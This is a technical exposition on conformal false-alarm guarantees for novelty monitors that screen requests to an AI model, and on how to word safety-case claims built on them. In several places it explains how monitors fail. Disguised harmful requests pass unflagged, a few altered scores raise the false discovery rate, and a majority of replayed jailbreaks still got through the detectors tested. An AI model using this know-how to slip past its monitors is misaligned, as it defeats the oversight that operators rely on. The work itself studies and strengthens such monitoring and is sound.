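### Testing a calibration set for contamination

*Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* provides tests that let an operator with a small trusted sample check whether a larger set of candidates has an excessive share of novelties before using it. The calculation covers each possible number of familiar inputs among the candidates and uses the exact distribution of their ranks. It drops the novelties' contribution in a way that can only make the test more conservative, so the test is valid whatever scores the novelties receive.

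In an experiment with retinal images, each of ten suppliers provided 40 images, which the tests compared with 40 trusted ones. The best test identified 81 percent of the suppliers whose contamination exceeded 10 percent. The task was fairly easy because contamination levels were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so most were far above the 10 percent limit.

Low levels of contamination are much harder to detect. Suppose the operator has 99 trusted requests and counts how many of the 999 candidates outscore all of them. If every candidate is familiar, the expected count is about ten, but it varies so much that a test at the 5 percent level flags contamination only when the count is at least 32. With 20 contaminants that outscore every familiar request, the count reaches 32 only about 31 percent of the time. A calibration set can therefore pass this test and contain enough contaminants to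 hide novelties at α = 0.02.

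## When familiar inputs change after calibration

Suppose the operator calibrates the request monitor in spring, and in autumn students start to send many more homework questions. Familiar requests now come from a different distribution, so they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. Flagging one of the extra homework questions is therefore a correct rejection of the null hypothesis that the monitor tests, but a false alarm to the operator, who considers homework questions ordinary. Statistical methods cannot determine which changes should still count as familiar, so the operator has to specify them before a method can test a null hypothesis that allows them.

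*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the choice with a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis from health records. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, the data change but the model still works, because the training data include many young adults and their risk is easier to predict. If patients arrive who are much older than any in the training data, or a new microbe makes children severely ill, the predictions may fail. A plain test of exchangeability can raise an alarm in all three cases.

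### Weighted p-values

The most common repair covers covariate shift, in which some kinds of familiar input become more or less frequent but inputs of each kind stay the same. In an earlier example, the monitor flagged a fifth of the requests from a small group and no other familiar requests. The group made up 5% of familiar traffic, so the false-alarm rate was 1%. If the group grows to 20%, the rate rises to 0.2 × 20% = 4%, and a batch with 950 familiar requests produces 38 false alarms on average instead of 9.5.

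To correct for this, the operator gives each input a weight equal to the density ratio

w(x) = density of x among familiar inputs now / density of x among familiar inputs at calibration.

The small group gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and the other requests get 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84. With larger scores meaning more unusual, the weighted conformal p-value is

p = (w(new input) + total weight of calibration inputs that score at least as high) / (w(new input) + total weight of all calibration inputs).

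If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose 50 of the 999 calibration requests belong to the small group, and they outscore all the others. A new request from this group that scores below exactly nine of them has an ordinary p-value of 10/1,000 = 0.01, so the monitor flags it. Its weighted p-value is (4 + 9 × 4)/1,003 ≈ 0.04, so the monitor lets it through. The weighted rule p ≤ 0.01 flags a familiar request from the small group only if at most one of the 50 scores higher, which has probability 2/51. The overall false-alarm rate is therefore 0.2 × 2/51, or about 0.8 percent.

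The proof changes only one step of the rank argument. We pool the new request with the calibration requests and disregard which one is new. Under covariate shift, each member of the pool is the new one with probability proportional to its weight, instead of with equal probability as under exchangeability. The members that would have p ≤ t if they were new are the highest-scoring ones, and together they hold at most a share t of the total weight. The new request is therefore one of them with probability at most t.

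Weights can only correct for kinds of input that the calibration set covers. If the service opens in a country whose language never occurred in the calibration traffic, the density ratio for that language is infinite. Reweighting the 999 requests can't show how its speakers' ordinary requests score, so the operator has to collect new calibration data. Weights also don't correct for changes within a kind. If homework questions themselves change, adjusting for how common they are leaves the p-values invalid.

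### Where the weights come from

Sometimes the operator knows the weights. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) gives the example of a reference set of normal transactions that includes extra transactions from female users to balance the sexes. The sampling rule then determines the density ratio.

More often the operator has to estimate the weights. In *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from test inputs. An input's estimated weight is the odds that it belongs to the test set, adjusted for the sizes of the two sets. They also cap extreme weights, which makes the p-values more stable but less accurate if the extreme weights were right.

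This method is risky in novelty detection because the test batch also contains the novelties. A classifier that used every feature and learned perfectly would estimate how the whole batch differs from the calibration data, not only its familiar part. The resulting weights would make the novelties look familiar, and the monitor could miss most of them, as it does when the operator calibrates on unscreened traffic.

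A safer choice is to let the weights depend only on a few variables whose changes the operator is willing to accept, such as language or time of day. Jin and Candès allow this, and it makes the null hypothesis explicit. If the weights depend on language, for example, a change in the mix of languages counts as familiar, but a change in what the speakers of one language ask does not.

### BH with weighted p-values

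Weighting can break the positive dependence (PRDS) that BH's proof relies on. With unequal weights, a p-value may be small because the calibration set contains few heavily weighted inputs, rather than because the calibration scores are low. Having few such inputs can push other p-values up.

Suppose there are 100 calibration requests. Light ones have weight 1, and heavy ones have weight 10 and outscore all the light ones. Request i is light and outscores every light calibration request but no heavy one. Request j is heavy and outscores everything. Their p-values depend on how many heavy requests the calibration set happens to contain:

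| Heavy calibration requests | pᵢ | pⱼ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.176 | 0.078 |

As pᵢ rises, pⱼ falls. The table only illustrates the mechanism, but Jin and Candès prove that PRDS fails for some distributions and weights. They also prove that BH still controls the FDR in the limit of a large calibration set if the weights are bounded. In all their experiments, BH kept the FDR within its target. These results left open whether BH always controls the FDR in finite samples.

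*Almost Controlled* (Lim, 2026) proves that the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure can exceed its false discovery rate (FDR) target when applied to weighted conformal p-values. The example comes from a related problem, selecting candidates whose unknown outcomes exceed a threshold. With 80 calibration inputs, eight test inputs, a target of 0.1 and a largest weight 137 times the smallest, the FDR is about 0.114, or 1.136 times the target. Several promising candidates can share a p-value close to a BH cut-off. BH tends to select them, and so loosen its cut-off, with the same calibration sets that make the other candidates' p-values too small.

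Lim's second example has only familiar inputs, so it applies directly to novelty detection. With five calibration inputs and two test inputs, the FDR is 0.80021, barely above the target of 0.8.

Lim also bounds the excess. If B is the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight and B ≤ n, then FDR/α − 1 is at most about

1.6 × √(Bm/(nα))

when Bm/(nα) is small. For the monitor, B is 4/0.84 ≈ 4.75, and Bm/(nα) is about 48, so the bound gives no useful limit. To guarantee an FDR of at most 0.13 at α = 0.1, the monitor would need about 1.8 million calibration requests. The truth is probably much less alarming. Lim searched for bad cases by computer, including novelty-detection problems, and the FDR never exceeded 1.52 times its target. In the 909 optimised cases, whenever B was at most a tenth of n, the relative excess stayed below 0.17 × √(Bm/(nα)). Lim offers this second formula as a rule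 of thumb, without a guarantee.

### Exact control with weighted conformalized selection

Jin and Candès restore the guarantee with weighted conformalized selection, a form of the conditional calibration described earlier for localized and integrative p-values. As before, a test input j is eligible for a flag if its p-value is at most αRⱼ/m, where Rⱼ is the number of inputs BH would flag if j joined the calibration set and had a p-value of zero. The method now recomputes every other test input's p-value as the share of the enlarged calibration set's weight that belongs to inputs with higher scores.

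To prune the eligible inputs, the procedure draws a random number ξ between 0 and 1 and finds the largest r for which at least r eligible inputs have ξRⱼ ≤ r. It then flags the eligible inputs that satisfy this inequality. If j is familiar, its p-value does not depend on Rⱼ, given the pool of j and the calibration inputs. Each familiar input therefore adds at most α/m to the FDR, as in the direct proof for BH, so the FDR is at most π₀α.

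The exact procedure usually makes almost the same decisions as BH. In a simulation by Jin and Candès with 1,000 calibration inputs, 1,000 test inputs and a known shift, the two had nearly identical power. Jin and Candès also used records of a bank's marketing calls, treating the successful calls as novelties. The test set contained more older, married and educated people than the calibration set, and the two methods disagreed on at most five of about 3,700 test calls. A version of the exact procedure that prunes without random numbers did much worse in another experiment, selecting nothing.

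The guarantee requires correct weights. For the candidate-selection version, Jin and Candès prove that if the estimated weights are never wrong by more than a factor of γ, the FDR is at most about γ² times the target α. With a target of 10 percent, weights that are off by a factor of 1.2 can raise this bound to 14.4 percent, and weights that are off by a factor of two can raise it to almost 40 percent. The operator must also estimate the weights from data separate from both the calibration set and the test batch, which rules out a classifier trained on that batch.

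E-values offer another exact method, and Lee and colleagues extend their full conformal e-values to the case where familiar inputs undergo a known shift.

### Coarse p-values or unstable ones

Weighting also makes the smallest possible p-value depend on the input. An input that outscores the whole calibration set gets

p = w(new input) / (w(new input) + total calibration weight).

In the running example, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004 in the small group and 0.0008 outside it. At α = 0.1 and m = 1,000, BH can flag an unmistakable novelty in the small group only if it flags at least 40 requests in total, compared with at least nine for a novelty outside the group. The monitor therefore loses the most power in the small group, which is the part of its traffic that has grown.

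Hennhöfer and Preisach measure the loss of information by the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which is about 680 for the 999 calibration requests. It can be far lower if a few calibration inputs have most of the total weight.

As with unweighted p-values, adding randomness removes the minimum p-value but makes the flags depend on chance. An extreme request in the small group then gets a p-value anywhere between 0 and 0.004, and this range widens as an input's weight increases. Hennhöfer and Preisach propose to avoid both problems by fitting a smooth curve to the weighted calibration scores and computing p-values from its tail. In their experiments, this method detected anomalies where using the standard weighted p-values detected none. But the smooth p-values are valid only in the limit of large samples, so they lose the finite-sample guarantee, and the proof for weighted conformalized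 selection no longer applies to them.

### Dependence in time

Weights correct for a change in the distribution of individual inputs, but not for dependence among them. In the earlier example with correlated Monday and Tuesday data, the density ratio was 1 everywhere, so weighting would not have reduced the excess false alarms.

Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that spatial dependence causes the same problem, because an observation's location carries information about its value. Pedestrian counts depend on both time and place. In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) calibrate an alarm threshold for Melbourne's street counters, where activity drifts with the seasons. They acknowledge that the drift violates exchangeability and treat the conformal limit on false alarms as an "idealised target".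 Their system adjusts α during operation according to the observed error rate. A request monitor can do the same only if its operator can learn how many familiar requests arrived, for example by having reviewers check unflagged requests as well as flagged ones.

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues also cite proofs that split conformal methods remain approximately valid for many dependent processes, with a penalty in the error rate. The operator then has to justify an assumption about how strong the dependence is, which isn't needed when the data are exchangeable.

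### Testing exchangeability itself

An operator can also use a conformal test martingale to detect when the calibration data stop being representative. It computes a p-value for each new score by ranking it among all the scores so far, breaking ties at random. As long as the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the test as gambling against this uniform distribution.

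The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each request by f(p), where f is a non-negative function with an average of 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. One such bet is f(p) = 1.5 − p, which increases the wealth when p is below 0.5. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are uniform, the expected wealth stays at 1. The probability that the wealth ever reaches C is then at most 1/C by Ville's inequality, which *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) uses for this purpose. An operator who raises an alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

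The gambler may look only at the p-values. According to *Betting on Moments* (2026), a bet that used the full data and was fair under every exchangeable distribution could never win or lose anything.

An alarm means the stream as a whole has changed. It does not identify the novel requests or show whether the change is harmful, and a change that leaves the p-values uniform raises no alarm. Prinster and colleagues make the test more selective by betting on weighted p-values, so that mild covariate shifts no longer count as evidence. In the sepsis example, their system adapts to the younger patients and raises an alarm for the much older ones, whom the original data do not cover. A second martingale, which uses only the patients' characteristics, helps find the cause. If it detects no change while the first raises an alarm, the relationship between characteristics and sepsis has probably changed.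 This diagnosis requires knowing which patients developed sepsis, and a request monitor often has no comparable outcome.

The alarm can come very late. A gambler who always bets 1.5 − p typically has a wealth of about 10⁻²⁰ after 1,000 ordinary requests, because the losses on large p-values outweigh the gains on small ones. After a change, the gambler must first win back these losses. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, construct a case in which, if the time before the change is long, the delay is almost certainly at least about 9 percent of that time. If the change came after a million requests, the alarm would take at least about 90,000 more. The evidence also weakens during the delay, because the monitor ranks each request against a history that includes more and more requests from after the change.

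Bhattacharyya and Ramdas solve this by starting a new bet at every request and giving each one a share of the initial wealth, so a bet that starts just after the change has no losses to recover. Their full method, which also learns the score, has a delay that grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions. They prove that no method can do better to first order. In a simulation where the mean of normal data rose by 1.2 standard deviations, a simpler version with restarts cut the delay by a factor of up to about 350.

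If occasional false alarms are acceptable, the operator can give every restarted bet a full unit of wealth. The average number of requests until a false alarm is then at least the alarm threshold. With a threshold of a million, the chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000 requests is at most 1 percent.

### Nominal and measured false-alarm rates at ATLAS

Particle physics provides a rare public comparison between the false-alarm rate a conformal threshold should give and the rate it did give. ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, records data in runs that consist of blocks of about a minute. Physicists discard blocks in which the detector malfunctioned. Wang (2026), in *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, built a benchmark from 39,828 blocks recorded in 2015 and 2016 and added artificial defects to some of them. Each method set its threshold on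 earlier runs, aiming to flag 1 percent of clean blocks, and Wang then measured the rate on later runs:

| Method and test data | Measured false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Learned detector, all test periods together | 1.0% |
| Learned detector, eight periods separately | 0.1% to 3.1% |
| Learned detector, trained on 2015 and tested on 2016 | 2.5% |
| Comparison with averages from other runs | 9% to 19% |

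The overall rate matched the target, but only because too few alarms in six periods offset too many in the other two. One run caused most of the excess in the worst period. One version of the detector flagged 79 of the run's 140 clean blocks. Without that run, the rate for the period would have been 0.7 percent instead of 2.6 percent. Wang suspects that conditions changed during the run, but could not identify the cause from the public data.

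Runs differ from one another far more than blocks within a run do, so a score that compares a block with other runs mostly measures ordinary differences between runs. The learned detector in the last row compares each block with the rest of its own run, and its scores have nearly the same distribution in every run. It found 43 percent of the defective blocks at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Choosing such a score can therefore restore approximate exchangeability without weights.

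This choice also defines what counts as familiar. A novelty detector that compares blocks only within a run cannot find a fault that affects the whole run. In one run of the benchmark, every event that Wang read carried an error flag from one of the calorimeters. Finding such a fault requires a separate comparison between runs.

### Deliberately altered inputs

Someone may also alter test inputs on purpose. If the changes affect familiar inputs, those inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set and the FDR guarantee fails. Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, show that altering very few test scores, sometimes only one, can raise the FDR far above its target. The effect is small when BH flags many inputs, because a few more false alarms hardly change the proportion of flags that are false. A monitor that usually flags two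 or three requests per batch is much more exposed. Chen and colleagues mostly study an attacker who sees all the p-values and knows which inputs are familiar, which is more access than most outsiders have. However, they report that when nearly all inputs are familiar, an attacker who doesn't know which ones are does almost as well.

Making a harmful input look familiar violates none of the guarantee's assumptions, because the guarantee allows novel inputs to have any scores. Correct weights do not help, because they only adjust the comparison with familiar inputs. A test of exchangeability could detect the disguised inputs only if enough of them arrived to change the distribution of scores, and a single well-disguised request is not enough.

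## What a safety argument can and cannot take from these guarantees

Before deploying an AI system in a hazardous setting, an operator may have to convince a regulator that it is acceptably safe. The usual document for this is a safety case, which sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the argument connecting them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case covers one system, used for a given purpose in a given environment, and its writers revise it until the system goes out of service. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

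Authors sometimes present evidence for a safety claim without explaining how it supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a framework for frontier AI that does this for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A false-alarm guarantee is easy to misuse in this way, because a proved 1 percent limit on false alarms looks like a safety result.

### A tempting argument

Suppose the operator of the request monitor reasons as follows:

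1. The monitor flags at most 1 percent of familiar requests.
2. It therefore makes the wrong decision about at most 1 percent of all requests.
3. Dangerous requests are unfamiliar, so letting one pass is a wrong decision.
4. The monitor therefore lets at most 1 percent of dangerous requests pass.

Conformal calibration guarantees the first statement, but the second does not follow from it. The guarantee is

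P(flagged | familiar) ≤ 0.01,

and the operator wants

P(not flagged | dangerous) ≤ 0.01.

A limit on the probability that a monitor flags a normal request does not limit the probability that it misses a dangerous one, because the guarantee makes no assumption about novelties that would connect the two. For example, a monitor that never flags anything satisfies the guarantee and lets every dangerous request pass.

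The argument has two further faults. Even if the second statement were true, the fourth would not follow. The ten wrong decisions in a batch of 1,000 could all be dangerous requests that passed, which would be a fifth of the 50 dangerous requests. The third statement is also false in general, because a dangerous request can look like ordinary traffic.

In the first example batch, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of familiar requests and missed 20 of the 50 novelties. If all 50 were dangerous, that is 40 times the average of 0.5 misses per batch expected by an argument that treats the 1 percent false-alarm rate as the miss rate. The argument needs the further premise that at least 99 percent of dangerous requests score above the threshold, which familiar data cannot support.

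### "Distribution-free" does not mean valid everywhere

Statisticians call conformal guarantees distribution-free because the guarantees hold for any distribution of familiar inputs, but they still require new familiar inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes conformal prediction as distribution-free "under exchangeability".

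Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, found that some medical papers omit this condition. Some describe the conformal score as if it measured absolute strangeness or could detect a shift in the data. Others cite methods for shifted data as if they needed no further assumptions, although the user still has to choose which shifts to cover.

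*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows how a change in conditions can break a guarantee. It calibrated sets of possible answers from four language models to contain the correct answer 90 percent of the time. The sets met that target when the models answered alone, but the rate fell to 73.9 percent when the models first saw peers all give the same wrong answer.

Bista and colleagues found a smaller failure in their phishing filter, ConformalGuard. When they calibrated BERT scores on legitimate emails from one collection and tested on those from another, the false-alarm rate was 2.1 percent, against a target of 1 percent. GPT-4o's rate was 1.7 percent when they swapped the collections, and Claude's stayed below 1 percent both ways.

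They also give a general limit of α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the two distributions of legitimate email (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event). A simple classifier could identify the source of an email in their corpus with 97.7 percent accuracy, so ε is probably close to 1 and the limit is useless here. The measured excess was far smaller, but the operator could learn this only by testing on legitimate emails from the new source.

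### What the percentages and flags mean

An FDR of 10 percent is a share of the flags, not of all inputs. If a monitor flags 20 of 1,000 requests and two of the flags are wrong, the FDP is 10 percent, but the false alarms are only 0.2 percent of the requests.

An unflagged input is not necessarily safe, which matters when a system acts on the absence of a flag. ConformalGuard sorts emails into tiers:

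- It clears an email automatically if p is above 0.10.
- An analyst reviews the email if p is above 0.01 and at most 0.10.
- A specialist reviews it if p is above 0.005 and at most 0.01.
- The system blocks it, reversibly, if p is 0.005 or less.

The guarantee limits how many legitimate emails reach the last three tiers, but not how many malicious emails reach the first. In tests by Bista and colleagues, the first tier would have received 3 percent of malicious emails with Claude's scores and 4.7 percent with GPT-4o's.

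A flag means only that an input looks unusual to this detector, so a flagged input may not be dangerous. Li and colleagues argue that many common detectors treat an uncertain prediction, or a large distance from the training data in a network's internal features, as proof that an input is novel. They found that larger models and more data do not remove the resulting errors. Even when a flag is correct, the threat may be minor. Spam made up 71 percent of the emails that Bista and colleagues counted as malicious, so most of the filter's correct flags were probably for spam rather than phishing.

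### Averages and updates

The standard conformal guarantee averages over calibration sets, but an operator usually calibrates once. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, warn that confusing the average with the result of a single calibration can create an "unwarranted sense of safety". They calibrated a classifier of tissue images so that its sets of possible labels would contain the true one at least 90 percent of the time. The average over calibration sets met this target, but with only ten images per calibration set, 19 percent of calibration sets gave a rate below 85 percent. The theoretical figure, from the Beta distribution, is 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20 percent.

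Kladny and colleagues consider calibration-conditional guarantees useful only with very large calibration sets, which hospitals may be unable to collect. But for the request monitor, 999 calibration requests are enough to give such a guarantee at the stricter cut-off p ≤ 0.006.

The guarantee is also an average over inputs. Hullman cites a *Nature Medicine* commentary that credits conformal prediction with "personalized measures of uncertainty", which it cannot provide without further assumptions. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) says average guarantees can be "dangerously misleading" in safety-critical settings, because safe decisions elsewhere can hide a risky one. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives a similar warning about subgroups. But some versions of conformal prediction do give guarantees for separate groups, so Hullman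 also criticises sceptics who dismiss all conformal methods because the simplest version gives only an average.

A guarantee also applies only to the version of the system that the operator calibrated. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, explains that retraining can introduce errors apparently unrelated to the change that prompted it. Bista and colleagues recommend recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt. To recalibrate, the operator freezes the new scorer, then collects and scores fresh legitimate emails before deploying the scorer. If a detector reads the internal activations of the AI model it protects, as the SCOPE gate does, updating that model also changes the scores.

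Fresh calibration data can be biased. Bista and colleagues point out that emails with a confirmed legitimate label are not a random sample, because they come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews and customers' reports. Suppose an operator recalibrated the same scorer only on emails that it had cleared automatically. These exclude roughly the most unusual tenth of legitimate emails. A threshold of p ≤ 0.01 would then flag that whole tenth and 1 percent of the rest, for a false-alarm rate of about 11 percent.

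### Guaranteed and measured results for language models

ConformalGuard gives the same kind of false-alarm guarantee with all three of its scoring models, but the models detect very different shares of malicious emails:

| Scoring model | Detected at α = 0.001 | Detected at α = 0.01 | Detected at α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 96.8% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 87.5% | 97.0% |
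| GPT-4o | 56.4% | 56.4% | 95.3% |

BERT had trained on emails from the same collections, while the other two had no task-specific training and gave coarse scores. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness in its output, a single run detected 28.5 percent of malicious emails at α = 0.01, and the average of three runs detected 73.2 percent. The false-alarm rate was about 0.5 percent in both cases. Averaging improved detection by making the scores finer, and the guarantee stayed the same.

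*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a known attack method, so the familiar inputs are themselves attacks. For each known method, the detector ranks a prompt's internal representation against calibration prompts from that method. One version, Persist-3, averages the evidence against each method over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if even the best-fitting method fits poorly for three steps in a row. Another, SR-DKW, accumulates evidence over the whole stream.

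Each p-value is valid for its own attack method, but this does not guarantee a chosen false-alarm rate for the stream. Qian and colleagues set the alarm threshold on validation data, and they acknowledge that their bound on false alarms does not guarantee a preset rate for a threshold chosen this way. In the main test, neither Persist-3 nor SR-DKW raised an alarm in any of 1,835 streams from a single known method. When a stream switched to an unseen method, Persist-3 detected the switch 46 percent of the time and SR-DKW 65 percent. These detection rates are uncertain because there were only eleven attack methods, and the 95 percent interval for Persist-3 runs from 34 to 63 percent.

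New methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect. Qian and colleagues also prove that no detector using these p-values can distinguish a new method from a known one if both produce the same distribution of p-values.

A stream of known jailbreaks should raise no alarm, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence of safety. The operator needs a separate filter for known attacks. Qian and colleagues replayed recorded attacks against two such filters, counting only attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding SR-DKW raised the share blocked from 39.7 to 49.7 percent with one filter and from 30.4 to 40.0 percent with the other. These figures assume that escalating a prompt always prevents the harmful response. Even under that assumption, more than half of the attacks got through in both cases.

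*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* tests monitors that watch a model's output as it appears. The paper's own threshold rules kept false alarms within their limits, either on average or with high probability over calibration sets. The monitors detected nearly all the harmful outputs in one collection, where the scoring model had been trained for the task. On red-teaming conversations, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, the monitors used a general safety classifier and detected fewer than 80 percent.

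The paper also controls misses by setting the threshold on labelled unsafe outputs. As with the reversed test on known novelties, this guarantee covers only new unsafe outputs that are exchangeable with the labelled ones. Limiting misses tightly produced many false alarms. The experiment used wrong answers to mathematical problems as the unsafe outputs, so it provides no evidence about harmful conversations.

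### What a false-alarm limit is good for

A known false-alarm rate lets the operator plan how much analyst time monitoring will take. Bista and colleagues give the example of a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, of which 1 percent are phishing. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, analysts must review about 500 legitimate emails a day, and at 1.5 percent, about 750. If each email takes three minutes, the higher rate adds about 12 hours of work a day.

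Fewer false alarms can also help people act on real ones. Adelard warns that operators may start to ignore a sensor with many false positives, even when an alarm is genuine.

Setting detectors to the same false-alarm limit also makes them easier to compare. With tuned thresholds, GPT-4o detected 88.7 percent of malicious emails, about 5 percentage points less than Claude, but both exceeded the 1 percent limit on false alarms. After conformal calibration, the gap grew to 31 points. Bista and colleagues would reject this GPT-4o scorer for use at a 1 percent limit.

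No method can bound misses on wholly unknown threats, so it would be unfair to reject conformal monitoring for this limit. A filter trained on past attacks has measured detection rates only for attacks like those in its tests. According to *SoK*, formal verification gives a universal guarantee, but only over an explicitly specified model or set of changes to the input. A threat that nobody has thought of may fall outside that specification. *SoK* therefore recommends stating which kind of guarantee covers which component.

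Safety engineers differ in how much weight they give to detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) includes it among the methods needed to assure systems that face novel situations. Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors for this purpose, because they depend on training data and so share many of the weaknesses of the AI component they monitor. The two positions are compatible if the monitor is one safeguard among several and the system stays acceptably safe when the monitor misses an unfamiliar input.

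### What the operator must add

The operator first needs measured detection rates for named kinds of novelty. Suppose the monitor misses a fraction q of prompts from one source. The chance of no misses in N independent trials is (1 − q)ᴺ, which falls to 5 percent when q is about 3/N. An operator who sees no misses can therefore be 95 percent confident that q is at most about 3/N. With 300 trials, this bound is 1 percent, and it rises to about 3.5 percent if the monitor misses 5 of them.

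The bound applies only to that kind of novelty. If the operator tests 20 kinds and wants all 20 bounds to hold together with 95 percent confidence, each bound rises to about 6/N, so a 1 percent bound needs 600 trials per kind. The trials must also be independent, so 300 rewordings of one prompt provide much less evidence than 300 separately created prompts. The operator must fix the detector and its threshold before the test and keep the test prompts out of training.

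The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Zero alarms in 1,835 streams would give an upper bound of 0.16 percent on the false-alarm rate if the streams were independent. When Qian and colleagues split the same pool of prompts again and recalibrated the threshold, Persist-3 raised 10 false alarms in 2,425 streams, or 0.41 percent. The bound from one test may therefore not hold for a recalibrated detector.

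Next, the operator needs regular checks for shift, such as a test of exchangeability, and a plan for responding to alarms. Bista and colleagues note that monitoring can prompt a fallback or recalibration but cannot restore the old guarantee.

Reviewers should also inspect a random sample of unflagged requests. If they find nothing dangerous in 3,000, the operator can be 95 percent confident that at most 0.1 percent of unflagged requests in the sampled period were dangerous. With 100,000 unflagged requests a month, this still allows about 100 dangerous ones. This bound also doesn't apply to the next month, because an attacker can start sending more dangerous requests.

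Finally, the system needs a safe response to the dangerous inputs that the monitor misses. Adelard describes three ways to justify using an AI component that may fail:

- Its failures cannot cause a hazard.
- Other components prevent the hazard.
- The component reduces greater risks than it creates.

A physical stop that keeps a valve from opening too far can support the first justification, because it works whether or not the input is familiar. Similarly, the operator of a shop's assistant could require staff approval for every refund.

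If the monitor misses 40 percent of dangerous requests and staff wrongly approve 10 percent, both safeguards fail on 4 percent when their errors are independent. If the same deceptive requests fool both, the figure could be as high as 10 percent. A safety case should use the higher figure unless the operator has evidence that the errors are independent.

### A claim worded correctly

Suppose the operator uses the stricter cut-off p ≤ 0.006 and has tested the monitor on two sources of jailbreak prompts. The safety case could then include this claim:

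> This claim covers version 3 of the monitor, used with version 7 of the assistant. The operator fixed both versions and the cut-off before calibrating on 999 requests drawn at random from March's familiar traffic. If those requests and new familiar requests are independent draws from the same distribution, the operator is 90 percent confident that the monitor flags at most 1 percent of new familiar requests. The rate may be higher for some groups of users. In tests on prompts drawn independently from each source, the monitor flagged all 300 from source A and 295 of 300 from source B. The operator is 95 percent confident that the monitor misses at most 1 percent of prompts from source A, and separately 95 percent confident that it misses at most 3.5 percent from source B. These bounds apply only while the sources stay the same. The operator claims no detection rate for other novelties, or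 for dangerous requests that resemble familiar ones. Some unflagged requests may be dangerous, so the assistant cannot issue refunds or change accounts without staff approval. This claim lapses if the operator changes the monitor, the assistant or its prompt, or if the weekly check for shift raises an alarm.
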